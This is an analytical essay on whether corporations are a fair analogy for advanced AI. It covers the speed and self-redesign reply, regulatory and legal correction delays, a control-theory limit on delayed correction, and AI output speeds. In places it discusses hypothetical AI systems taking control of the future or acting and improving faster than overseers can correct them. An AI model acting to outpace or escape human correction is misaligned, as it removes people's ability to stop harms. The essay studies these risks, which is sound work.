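# Speed and self-redesign as differences between human institutions and advanced AI

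## The corporation objection and the reply from speed and self-redesign

Corporations, markets, government agencies and states pursue goals that often differ from what most people want. They can also do things that no single person can, such as design an airliner or supply a city with food. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) compare these institutions with the advanced AI that some researchers fear, which would outperform people at most intellectual work and pursue goals its makers did not intend. According to the *corporation objection*, the reasoning that leads people to expect catastrophe from advanced AI is flawed if it would also lead them to expect catastrophe from corporations, which have existed for centuries without destroying humanity.

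A common reply is that institutions can move only as fast as the people in them think, and cannot rewrite those people's minds, so courts, regulators and the public have time to notice a harm and stop it. Advanced AI might not leave them that time. These differences in speed and self-redesign are *disanalogies* if they block the inference from institutions to AI, and whether they do depends as much on facts about institutions as on facts about AI.

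### What people have used the comparison for

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hacker congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the novelist Charles Stross warned about corporations by describing them as "very old, very slow" AIs. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when a British statute let anyone register a company for a fee. His model was the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which ends up turning everything within reach into paperclips. He argued that every company has a similar goal beneath its official one, which is revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. He described the car industry, together with oil, road building and insurance, as a paperclip-maximising ecosystem that bends planning law to its needs and kills about 1.25 million people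 a year.

Stross does not expect self-improving AI and regards the idea as religion in disguise. Yet his wording contains both parts of the later reply, speed and self-redesign. He calls companies *slow* and describes the paperclip maximiser as a machine that can improve itself.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang published a similar comparison that same month. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields. In the extracts in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future AI* (2022), Chiang remarks that corporations, which already surround us, are machines with no capacity to step back and question their own course. The people in charge of them presumably have that capacity, but capitalism does not reward them for using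 it. Chiang himself worries about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. Cory Doctorow, writing at Boing Boing, counted himself with Stross and Chiang as a believer in "slow AIs". More recently, Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, takes up the comparison for people who work in education.

In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander agrees with Chiang that companies and future AI are both "non-human optimizers", but rejects the conclusion he thinks Chiang draws from the likeness. He accepts that Facebook is made up of people who know that users value offline friendships, yet has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But he points out that fusion power plants resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power plants will never exist. Some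 of his readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and was not trying to refute anything about AI. They are partly right, because although Chiang does write that the fears, while probably genuine, need not reflect a real threat, he supports this mainly with a diagnosis of the people who hold them.

Others find the same companies reassuring. The plainest case is Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, which calls corporations "sociopaths" that have done great damage but says they mostly obey the law and supply useful things, and that companies run by machines will do the same. (Its outlook is much worse for governments with superintelligent machines, because governments write their own laws.) In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) offers more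 cautious reassurance. He judges the risk of an AI takeover "very small" and the "Terminator" scenario implausible, though he asserts this and does not derive it from the record of corporations. He does argue that a corporation meets the textbook definition of an intelligent agent, something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if company and founder had been one agent.

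Most of Kuipers's essay uses the comparison in a third way, as a source of lessons in control. He asks how a society gets powerful artificial agents to behave well. Law sets a minimum, and social pressure adds to it by making individuals feel shame and guilt. A company cannot feel either, so he suggests that companies draw on the conscience of their human members. Anyone who hopes to govern AI as societies govern firms, through liability, licences and inspections, is making a similar move. The reply from speed and self-redesign counts against this use of the comparison as much as against the reassurance. If the controls work because companies are slow and consist of people, they may not work on something that is fast and contains no people. Kuipers imagines such a company, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or shareholders.

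### Grace's substitution

Katja Grace stated the objection precisely in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent loss.) She begins with the case she wants to test, which in outline runs as follows.

- **I.** Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable; machine-learning training may produce it without anyone's intending it; and a system with somewhat inconsistent goals may come under pressure to make them consistent.
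- **II.** The outcomes such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. Most goals give their holder a reason to seek control of everything, and even values close to human ones might produce a worthless future. Goals that are useful for a while and deadly later are easy to find. Nobody knows a reliable procedure for giving a powerful system any specific goal.
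- **III.** If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans. They might do so rapidly, through extreme technological or strategic ability or through a cycle of self-improvement, or gradually, by gathering more power and resources than people have.

Grace then rewrites the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system", and most of it still reads naturally. Goal-directed companies do better than aimless ones. Nobody knows how to give a company a goal that covers everything people care about, and Grace's example of a goal that is profitable for a while but ruins society later, maximising company revenue, was already a corporate goal. Large companies gather power and command more intelligence than any one person. A couple of parts don't apply (companies aren't produced by machine-learning training,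 for example), but Grace judges them inessential. The conclusion would then be that corporations will very likely take control of the future away from humans, which hardly anyone believes. Grace thinks corporations cause real problems, but ones that people and their other organisations can keep under control, for some meaning of "control".

She anticipates the reply that corporations differ from AI because they are made up of people who can restrain them somewhat, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. Any of these might be true, but anyone who cites such a difference must add it to the original argument, so that the argument applies to AI and not to corporations.

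Grace's substitution shows that steps I to III, as they stand, cannot be the whole reason to think AI deadly, since they also fit something that humanity has survived. It points to a missing premise but gives no positive reason to think AI safe. Grace calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but does not see how one would reach the view that it is overwhelmingly likely. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) later set out a shorter version of the case for existential risk from AI, and the counterarguments on the AI Impacts blog, where the list first appeared, include the observation that "we need an explanation" of why corporations are not an existential risk.

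In an early response, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) contend that her objections either have answers in existing work or disappear once the argument is restated slightly, and she had asked for such a restatement. Another early response, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, disputes the choice of comparison. The governments of the United States and China are larger and more powerful than any company, so we should examine their record instead. This seems right, and it is why the comparison here is with institutions in general. States have a bloodier history than firms, so the wider comparison is less reassuring, but the logical point still holds because no state has ended humanity either.

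### The reply as a set of premises

The reply from speed and self-redesign is one candidate for the missing premise. Its parts are easier to test when they stand separately.

1. Institutions react at human speed, because their decisions pass through people.
2. Institutions cannot rewrite the cognition of their members. They can change plans, rules, staff and tools, but not how a human brain works.
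3. Because of 1 and 2, the harms that institutions cause unfold slowly enough for courts, regulators and the public to correct them.
4. Advanced AI lacks both limits. It can act much faster than people, and it can change the processes by which it thinks.
5. Therefore the record of institutions, which have stayed correctable so far, does not carry over to advanced AI.

Premises 1 and 2 describe institutions as they are, and people can check them today. Premise 3 is a causal claim that is stronger than it may look: institutions have stayed controllable *because of* these two limits. Someone else might credit rival institutions, or employees who refuse orders. Premise 4 is partly a forecast. The conclusion removes one reason for reassurance about advanced AI, but other arguments are needed to show that it is dangerous, let alone that it will be catastrophic.

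Adding the reply to Grace's outline would change step III to read, roughly, that AI systems with bad goals could take control of the future if they act, or improve themselves, faster than people can correct them. The corporate version of this step fails because corporations do not meet the condition, which meets her demand. But anyone who uses the amended argument needs evidence that AI will meet the condition.

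The amendment also fits her rapid route to catastrophe better than her gradual one. The rapid route already mentions self-improvement, a term that is awkward in the corporate version. On the gradual route, AI systems accumulate more than people do, over any length of time, much as large companies do now, so a difference in speed does little to distinguish AI systems from companies. Self-redesign might distinguish them if it made AI hard to correct even when it changed slowly.

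*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputed premise 2 well before Grace wrote. It counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation and concludes that many organisations already work to enhance their own cognitive powers, by buying computing resources and funding AI research. The post quotes Luke Muehlhauser's contrary view that the brains in an organisation can be no larger than skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The disagreement is partly over what counts as self-redesign, which here means a system changing the processes by which it thinks, as distinct from its plans, rules or tools. The post would count an organisation's data centre as part of those processes, while Muehlhauser would count it as a tool.

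### Speed of what?

An institution can be fast in one sense and slow in another. *Latency* is the time a system takes to respond to one event, and *throughput* is the amount of work it completes in a given time. A tax office with twenty thousand clerks processes millions of returns a year but may still need two months to answer a letter. Hiring another twenty thousand clerks could double its throughput, but each letter would still have to wait for someone to read it, think and consult a superior.

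Premise 1 is about latency. Nobody denies that institutions have superhuman throughput. AISafety.info, a site that answers introductory questions about AI risk, puts the contrast in terms that it takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind: they can design every part of a smartphone at once, or sell coffee in thousands of places. They have no superhuman speed, since no number of people working together will write an operating system in one minute. (Nor, on this account, do they have superhuman quality of thought, as ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity.)

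A second distinction, independent of the first, is between *action speed*, which is how fast a given system decides and acts, and *improvement speed*, which is how fast successive versions become more capable. A pocket calculator has a very high action speed within its small domain and an improvement speed of zero. A research laboratory may take months over every decision and still produce a much better machine each year.

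The two kinds of speed would prevent correction in different ways. High action speed lets a system finish doing harm before anyone responds. With high improvement speed, regulators may respond promptly and still fail, because their tests and rules were designed for a version that no longer exists. Evidence that AI acts quickly does not show that it improves quickly, so each half of premise 4 needs its own evidence.

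Self-redesign also differs from improvement speed, since it is an ability and not a rate. A system might be able to alter its own thinking but gain very little from each change. Grace makes this point about feedback loops in general, noting that they can run at very different rates and that technology has long helped to improve technology without an explosion. If self-redesign is to threaten correction by way of speed, Premise 4 therefore needs the further assumption that the changes a system makes to itself bring significant gains, and soon.

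### Yudkowsky's list of differences

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, lists nine potential differences between corporations and a paperclip maximiser. The maximiser is a hypothetical extreme, not an existing system. The right-hand column sorts the nine by the two differences in the reply.

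| What a paperclip maximiser could have that a corporation lacks | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Much higher returns on investment in its own thinking, because it can optimise its algorithms at a lower level | Self-redesign |
| Much faster step-by-step thought | Speed (action) |
| One very large mind with high internal bandwidth, in place of many people who talk to each other | Neither |
| Perfectly cooperative copies of itself, as many as its computing power allows | Neither |
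| A strong short-term lead over rival AI projects after an intelligence explosion | Both (self-redesign and improvement speed) |
| Enough intelligence to overcome a poor material starting position, for example by designing organisms or nanotechnology | Neither |
| Tactics that no human has ever imagined | Neither |
| Thoughts and actions that are over before people or corporations can react | Speed (action) |
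| An actual motive to kill all opposition and turn everything into paperclips | Neither |

Some of the sorting is debatable. Copies raise throughput, for instance, so one could loosely count them under speed, but they do not shorten any one copy's reaction time. On a strict reading, five of the nine items do not directly concern speed or self-redesign. Yudkowsky also describes restraints on corporations that are not on the list. Corporations operate among rivals, governments and a public that run at the same speed as they do, and their managers face personal legal risk. The reply from speed and self-redesign is therefore only part of a larger case, and someone could reject it and still think, on other grounds, that corporations are a poor guide to AI.

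Yudkowsky calls the argument that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations "precedented therefore harmless" reasoning. He calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable. He makes both charges conditional on accepting that the differences between superintelligences and corporations are relevant to the question at hand. The labels alone therefore don't rebut a critic like Grace, who asks which differences matter and why.

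Some people instead answer the corporation objection by saying that AI will be coherent and corporations are not. A coherent agent in this sense maximises expected utility, meaning that it ranks all outcomes consistently and always takes the action with the best average result by that ranking. Yudkowsky notes that neither corporations nor the humans in them meet the conditions of the theorems that describe such agents. Grace doubts that AI will come very close to meeting them. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real system falls short of it. A system can also push towards a goal in many situations without taking every chance to advance it, and Grace calls such machines "pseudo-agents".

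Defenders of the reply from speed and self-redesign can grant her all of this, because none of its five steps refers to maximisation. Suppose a pseudo-agent with no settled ranking of anything makes a harmful error and repeats it across a million transactions, finishing before anyone has looked at the first. It has escaped correction just as a perfect maximiser would. Defenders do still need a weaker form of step II, that advanced AI will sometimes do serious things that people would want to stop.

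## How institutions are corrected and how long it takes

Premise 3 of the reply is that institutions do harm slowly enough for courts, regulators and the public to stop them. Whether that is true depends on how long correction takes and how fast the harm grows in the meantime. A correction that takes ten years comes soon enough if the harm doubles every thirty years, but far too late if it doubles every month.

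A *correction cycle* runs from the start of a harm to its end, through detection, attribution, decision and enforcement. The *correction delay* is the time one cycle takes. Medicines are useful for studying the cycle because researchers have dated its steps for hundreds of products that companies or regulators withdrew.

### The steps of a correction

A harm is detected only when someone is in a position to see it and recognises it as unusual. Detection is slow when the harm is rare, appears long after its cause, or looks like an everyday complaint. For the slimming drugs in *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, the median time from launch to the first report of an adverse reaction was ten years. The median was 5.5 years for heart damage and 15 years for drug abuse, perhaps because people with heart trouble go to a doctor, while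 those abusing a drug often don't. In an extreme case from *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, ethyl nitrite was in use by 1850, but the first report of a death from it dates from 1977.

Attribution means linking the harm to a cause, and to whoever is responsible, firmly enough that someone with power will act on it. When a patient taking five medicines collapses, the doctor may not know which one caused it, or whether any of them did. Attribution stalls when several causes could produce the same harm, when the evidence is statistical, or when the responsible party holds the data and has money to spend on rival explanations.

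Deciding on a correction requires a body with authority over the responsible party, legal grounds for using that authority, and the will to use it. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a review of the world literature, reports a median of six years between the first reported adverse reaction and the first withdrawal, and three years for drugs launched after 1960. That interval includes the time taken to attribute the reaction to the drug as well as the time taken to decide on withdrawal. For the middle half of the post-1960 drugs, it ranged from less than a year to eight years.

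Enforcement applies a decision to everyone who causes the harm, but it stalls at national borders. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* covers 95 drugs that countries withdrew because of deaths. Only 26 of them left the market everywhere, and 16 stayed on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them. The longest gap between a first reported death and a withdrawal was 56 years, for phenobarbital, which Sweden withdrew in 1985. But doctors elsewhere still prescribe phenobarbital for epilepsy, so a long delay is not always a failure and sometimes reflects disagreement about whether a product does more harm than good.

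Even after enforcement, the harm may continue for a while because people have already taken the drug or breathed the dust, and some harms cannot be undone.

These figures cover only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. They exclude harmful drugs that nobody has identified, so the true typical delay is probably longer.

### Thalidomide, CFCs and tobacco

The table below dates the steps in three well-known corrections. Some dates are judgement calls, especially those for attribution, because people rarely become convinced all at once.

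| Step | Thalidomide | CFCs | Cigarettes in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | October 1957: sales start in West Germany | 1930s: industrial production starts | Early 20th century: smoking becomes a mass habit |
| Detection | 1960–61: clinics see unusual malformations | 1974: chemists predict ozone loss; 1985: measurements show it over Antarctica | 1950: large studies of lung cancer patients |
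| Attribution | November 1961 | 1974 as a hypothesis; 1987–88 from measurements | 1950 in research; 1964 in an official report |
| Decision | November 1961: the maker withdraws the drug | September 1987: Montreal Protocol | November 1998: settlement with 46 states |
| Enforcement | Within days in West Germany, months later in Canada and Japan | From 1989, with a phase-out in industrial countries by 1996 | After 1998, through payments and limits on marketing |
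| Harm ends | 1962, for most new births | The ozone layer is still recovering | It has not ended |

Thalidomide was a sedative that the West German firm Grünenthal sold without prescription, and pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe malformations, mostly of the limbs, in more than 10,000 children. Detection was slow because each clinic saw only a few cases. In November 1961 a Hamburg paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, connected the cases with the drug and warned the company. A newspaper printed his suspicion, and Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide about two weeks after the warning. Nearly all of the four years between launch and withdrawal were spent detecting the malformations and tracing them to the drug.

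In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. No one had yet observed the damage. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the gases had many other uses. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, thirteen years after the warning and two years after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. At first the treaty only required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992 as the evidence improved.

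The comparable figure for tobacco is 48 years, from 1950 to 1998. Large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In 1954 the American cigarette companies ran newspaper advertisements that disputed the link and promised more research. The US Surgeon General endorsed the finding in 1964, warning labels followed, and cigarette advertising on American television and radio ended in 1971. Yet smokers who sued the companies almost always lost. In 1994 Mississippi became the first state to sue for the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. In a 1998 settlement, the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on marketing. Smoking still kills several hundred thousand Americans a year.

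The four-year total for thalidomide runs from the start of sales, while the totals of 13 and 48 years run from a scientific warning. The decision on thalidomide came about two weeks after the warning, and CFCs took more than half a century if counted from the start of production. After a credible warning, the time to a decision therefore ranged from about two weeks to 48 years, even though the decision-makers in all three cases were humans, who think at about the same speed. The differences came from how much money was at stake, how easily the responsible party could dispute the evidence, and how many governments had to agree.

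### Rules and lawsuits

The three cases are famous, so they may not be typical. Official US figures give a better idea of how long the decision step usually takes.

An American agency that wants to set binding rules for a whole industry normally has to publish a draft, collect and answer comments, and be ready to defend the final rule in court. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 major rules as case studies. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14, though GAO cautioned that its information was limited. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports a longer average, more than seven years, for the standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed the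 long timelines on added procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the strict review that courts apply to OSHA's standards.

The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* disputes the view that American rulemaking is slow in general. It gives a median of 13 months and attributes long delays to particular agencies. The office that runs the Medicare health programme takes a median of just over a year to issue a rule, while the air pollution office of the Environmental Protection Agency typically takes two and a half years for a significant one. OSHA issued only four rules in the period Cato examined, and they took a decade on average. Cato says OSHA proceeds very deliberately because it expects a fight with industry over almost every rule. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from the campaign group Public Citizen, also found that delays were uneven. Rules with large economic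 effects took 41 percent longer than average, and those that also began with an early notice asking for public views took 4.4 years, twice as long as those without one.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because routine rules take about a year and rules that an industry has reason to resist take several. Correcting a powerful institution usually means writing a contested rule, so GAO's average of about four years seems a fair figure for the calculations below.

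Courts work on a similar timescale. In the year to 30 June 2026, the median time from filing to trial for civil cases was 33.7 months across federal district courts and 66.4 months in the District of Columbia, according to the U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*. About a quarter of pending civil cases were more than three years old. The U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* covers 355,243 civil cases that ended in the year to 30 September 2025, of which only 1,462 ended during a trial. The time to trial can overstate the delay, because most cases end earlier and a company may change its conduct as soon as it sees a lawsuit coming.

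Large cases tend to take longer. The federal government sued the cigarette companies for fraud in September 1999. The judge ruled against them in August 2006 and ordered them to publish corrective statements. The statements first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, after eleven years of appeals and arguments about the wording.

Both sets of figures leave out detection and most of attribution, because an agency or a plaintiff needs some evidence of harm before starting. A full correction cycle therefore takes longer than the rulemaking or lawsuit alone. Agencies can move faster in an emergency, however. According to GAO testimony to Congress on the same subject, OSHA can issue emergency temporary standards for urgent hazards without first going through its usual process.

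### How much a harm grows during the delay

If a harm doubles every T years and nothing restrains it during a delay of d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) in that time. The table applies this formula to some of the delays above, for three rates of growth.

| Delay (d) | 3 percent growth a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months (Cato's median rule) | 1.03 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
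| 33.7 months (median time to a civil trial) | 1.09 | 7 | 344 |
| 4 years (GAO's average for major rules) | 1.13 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 7 years (roughly OSHA's average) | 1.23 | 128 | about 2.1 million |

If the harm an institution does grows by three percent a year, about the pace of a growing economy, it doubles in 23 years. After a four-year rulemaking it is only about 13 percent greater, so a regulator has time to be slow, and even to get the rule wrong and start again. If the harm doubles every four months, it doubles twelve times during the same rulemaking and ends up about four thousand times its original size.

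If a regulator halved its delay from four years to two, the growth factor would fall from 1.13 to 1.06 in the slow case, which is barely worth the effort. In the fast case it would fall from 4,096 to 64, which is a large improvement, but the problem would still be 64 times as big as when people first noticed it.

No harm keeps doubling indefinitely. Markets saturate, victims run out or take precautions, and resources become scarce, so the larger numbers in the table mostly mean that the harm would have reached a natural limit before anyone acted. The last column is not a forecast about AI, because harm may not grow at the same rate as capability. A system that becomes twice as capable might do twice the harm, no more than before, or none for years and then a great deal at once. Anyone who uses the last column in an argument about AI has to show that some harm, not just some capability, grows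 at that pace.

### A limit on delayed correction

Much regulation is a series of adjustments, rather than the single correction at the end of the delay assumed in the calculation so far. An agency looks at the latest data, tightens or loosens its rules, and looks again. This process can fail altogether when the data are old or the rules take time to work.

A broom is fairly easy to balance on one's palm, but a pencil is nearly impossible, because a short stick falls faster and the hand always reacts to where the stick was a moment ago. According to *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020), a set of lecture slides on control engineering, a person whose nerves take 0.07 seconds to respond can reliably balance a stick only if it is longer than about half a metre, while a camera-guided machine with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance a four-centimetre one.

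The simplest equation for this situation is

x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−d).

Here x is how far things have departed from an acceptable level, and x′ is how fast that departure changes. Without correction, the departure grows at rate a = 0.693/T, where T is its doubling time. The correction has strength k and responds to the departure as it was a time d earlier. The situation is *stable* if the departure shrinks to zero in the long run.

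Stability places two demands on the correction. It must be stronger than the growth, so k has to be larger than a. But a strong correction based on old information overshoots. It goes on pushing after the departure has gone, creates a departure in the opposite direction, and then overreacts to that one, in swings that get larger each time. For any given strength there is a critical delay beyond which this happens, namely

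arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²).

When the correction strength k is ten times the growth rate a, the critical delay is about 0.15/a, or a fifth of a doubling time. When k is twice a, the critical delay is 0.60/a. As k falls towards a, the critical delay rises towards 1/a but never reaches it. Correction can therefore give stability only if **the delay d is shorter than 1/a, or about 1.44 doubling times**.

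The formula for the critical delay rests on a theorem in a standard textbook, Smith's *An Introduction to Delay Differential Equations with Applications to the Life Sciences* (2011). An equivalent theorem appears in *Variable-delay feedback control of unstable steady states in retarded time-delayed systems* (2010). In *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025), Kunisch and Rodrigues go from there to a limit that holds for every strength, a step they remark the literature does not state explicitly.

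If the harm grows 3 percent a year, the limit on response time is about 34 years, which OSHA would meet even at its slowest. If the harm doubles every year, the limit is 17 months, and if it doubles every four months, the limit is less than six months. A regulator that takes four years to respond would fail in both of these faster cases, however severe its penalties. More severe penalties would make the failure worse, because the overshoot grows with k.

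Engineers would want much more margin than this. Åström shows that the worst amplification of disturbances in such a system is at least e^(a·d), which equals the growth factor 2^(d/T) in the table. In the stick example he requires a·d to be below 0.33, so d must be less than about half a doubling time.

The equation is an illustration. Nobody has measured a and k for the tobacco industry, and a society has many correctors with different delays, including journalists, insurers, customers and courts, so a slow regulator may matter little if an insurer acts quickly. The equation is useful because it shows that when a harm grows fast, the delay itself can be the obstacle, and no amount of extra severity will make up for it.

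The equation describes a corrector who responds in proportion to one old reading. More elaborate rules, such as those that also take account of trends, can tolerate longer delays, but Middleton and Miller (2007) proved in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* that these have a limit too. Their result covers any fixed rule that combines past readings linearly and has to work for every delay from zero up to some maximum. If the uncontrolled system grows exponentially at rate a, that maximum is finite. In the simplest case it is 2/a, or 2.9 doubling times, though they warn that a rule that gets close to it would perform badly in practice. The limit is lower when a correction at first pushes the wrong way, as a ban might if people rushed to stock up before it took effect. In a worked example in *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis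 on time delay* (2019), where a is 0.1081, this lowers the maximum from 18.5 units of time to 18.3.

There are also ways around the limit. A corrector that knows the delay and has a good model of the system can respond to a forecast of the system's state when the correction takes effect. Kunisch and Rodrigues develop this method. But any error in today's estimate also grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) over the delay, so the method works best where growth is slow, which is where people need it least. Middleton and Miller cite earlier proofs that rules that vary over time can, in theory, handle a delay of any length.

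For institutions, the more practical ways around this problem are halts and rules made in advance. A halt stops the harm from growing, rather than trying to balance its growth with a measured amount of pressure. Stock exchanges do this when they stop trading in a falling market, and Grünenthal did it when it withdrew thalidomide. The harm still grows until the halt takes effect, but nothing overshoots afterwards, and people can then take as long as they like to think.

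A rule made in advance lets an institution make a decision before harm occurs. American law already required a company to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a drug was safe before selling it. When a firm applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence, and the application was still pending when news of the drug's harm came from Germany. Some American women received thalidomide in trials, but the country escaped most of the harm, even though nobody there had detected it before the Germans did. How fast a harm could grow matters much less if the activity that causes it needs permission to begin, provided that the people who grant permission know what to ask.

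### Does slowness lead to correction?

Premise 3 can mean that slow harms leave people time to correct them, or that people do correct them. The arithmetic supports the first reading, and the history of tobacco is evidence against the second.

By any of the limits above, governments had plenty of time to deal with cigarettes, but time alone did not ensure successful regulation. Smoking spread over decades, the main studies appeared in 1950, and an official report confirmed them in 1964. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 24 percent in 1998, before the settlement could have had any effect, as people learned of the danger and governments added taxes and restrictions. But for most of those decades no court or agency held the companies accountable, and millions of people died of smoking in the meantime.

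The record of medicines suggests that tobacco is not an isolated case. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found no association between how soon after a drug's launch doctors reported an adverse reaction and how quickly regulators then acted on the report, even among drugs launched after 1960.

When an institution causes harm slowly, it also has time to resist correction. Cigarette companies used that time to advertise, fund research meant to keep the question of harm open, lobby and hire lawyers. According to Cato, OSHA's deliberate pace is a response to the same sort of resistance. Much of the delay in correcting such harms comes from the dispute itself, so a regulator that thought faster would shorten it only a little.

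Correction after the fact therefore takes time, but having time does not ensure it. People corrected CFCs in 13 years and left the cigarette companies largely alone for 48, a difference that slowness alone can't explain. This weakens the claim in premise 3 that institutions have stayed controllable because they are slow. The worry about faster systems remains, because determined and captured regulators alike will fail to stop a harm that grows faster than they can correct it, unless somebody has arranged a halt or a rule beforehand.

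## How much faster AI systems think and act

The faster a system acts, the more harm it can do before anyone stops it. A company can get more done in a day by hiring more people, but it cannot react faster than the slowest person a decision has to pass through. In practice, companies react so slowly that even governments can sometimes keep up with them, which Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thinks is part of the reason governments can control companies at all. Miles points out that software could have both superhuman throughput and superhuman reaction times, a combination nobody has yet encountered in anything generally intelligent.

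### Why more people do not make a faster decision

Ten people can add up a list of a thousand numbers in roughly a tenth of the time one person needs, because each can take a hundred numbers. Computer scientists call such work *parallel*. In *serial* work, each step depends on the result of the step before. Miles gives the example of simulating a thousand seconds, where nobody can start on second 100 until second 99 is finished, so extra people don't help. Most real work mixes the two, so extra people shorten only part of it.

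Miles assumes for simplicity that companies don't use AI. Premise 1, that institutions react at human speed, holds only for decisions that people still make themselves. A bank's computer blocks a suspicious card payment without human approval, and stock markets are much more automated.

Unlike extra staff, faster thinking also shortens serial work. Someone who thought a hundred times as fast as other people could finish the thousand-second simulation in a hundredth of the time.

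### Clock rates and text

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses the term *speed superintelligence* for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. If it ran ten thousand times as fast as a brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To show how far machines could exceed human speed, Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast.

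That ratio doesn't measure how much faster a computer thinks, because very little happens in one cycle. Language models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training, needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A processor that did one operation per cycle would need 100 seconds to do that. AI companies cut this to about a hundredth of a second by using chips that do many thousands of operations at once, much as billions of neurons work at once in a brain. In that hundredth of a second, the processor goes through 20 million cycles, and a neuron could fire twice.

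The speed at which models produce text is a better guide. In 2025 and 2026 the leading commercial models typically wrote roughly 50 to 200 tokens a second for one user, and a few models on specialised chips exceeded 1,000. A hundred tokens a second is about 4,500 words a minute. An adult reads about 240 words a minute and types about 50, so a model at that speed writes roughly 19 times as fast as people read and 90 times as fast as they type.

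Even these ratios probably overstate the models' speed, because many models write out long reasoning before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning delay the start of the answer by 100 seconds. For questions about correction, the total time a task takes, including waiting, checking and false starts, is a more useful measure.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a widely used set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and he grew tired of the crashes and memory leaks that resulted. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines into Rust, another language, in 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising. The agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which bought Bun in December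 2025 and employs Sumner.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. At that rate, the roughly one million lines in the finished change would have taken 13 hours.

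Slower work took up most of the other ten days or so. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* puts the translation at about two days and the repair of around 16,000 compiler errors, which stopped the new code from building, at about 12 hours. Much of the remaining time went on getting the program to run and pass its tests on six kinds of computer system. Some tests took more than a minute each, one slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

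The agents produced 690 million tokens in total, an average of 726 a second. If all 64 had worked the whole time, each would have averaged only 11 a second, far below the speed at which a model can write. They produced nearly 700 tokens for every line in the finished change, although a line of code usually contains ten or twenty. Output per second is therefore a poor predictor of how long a job will take.

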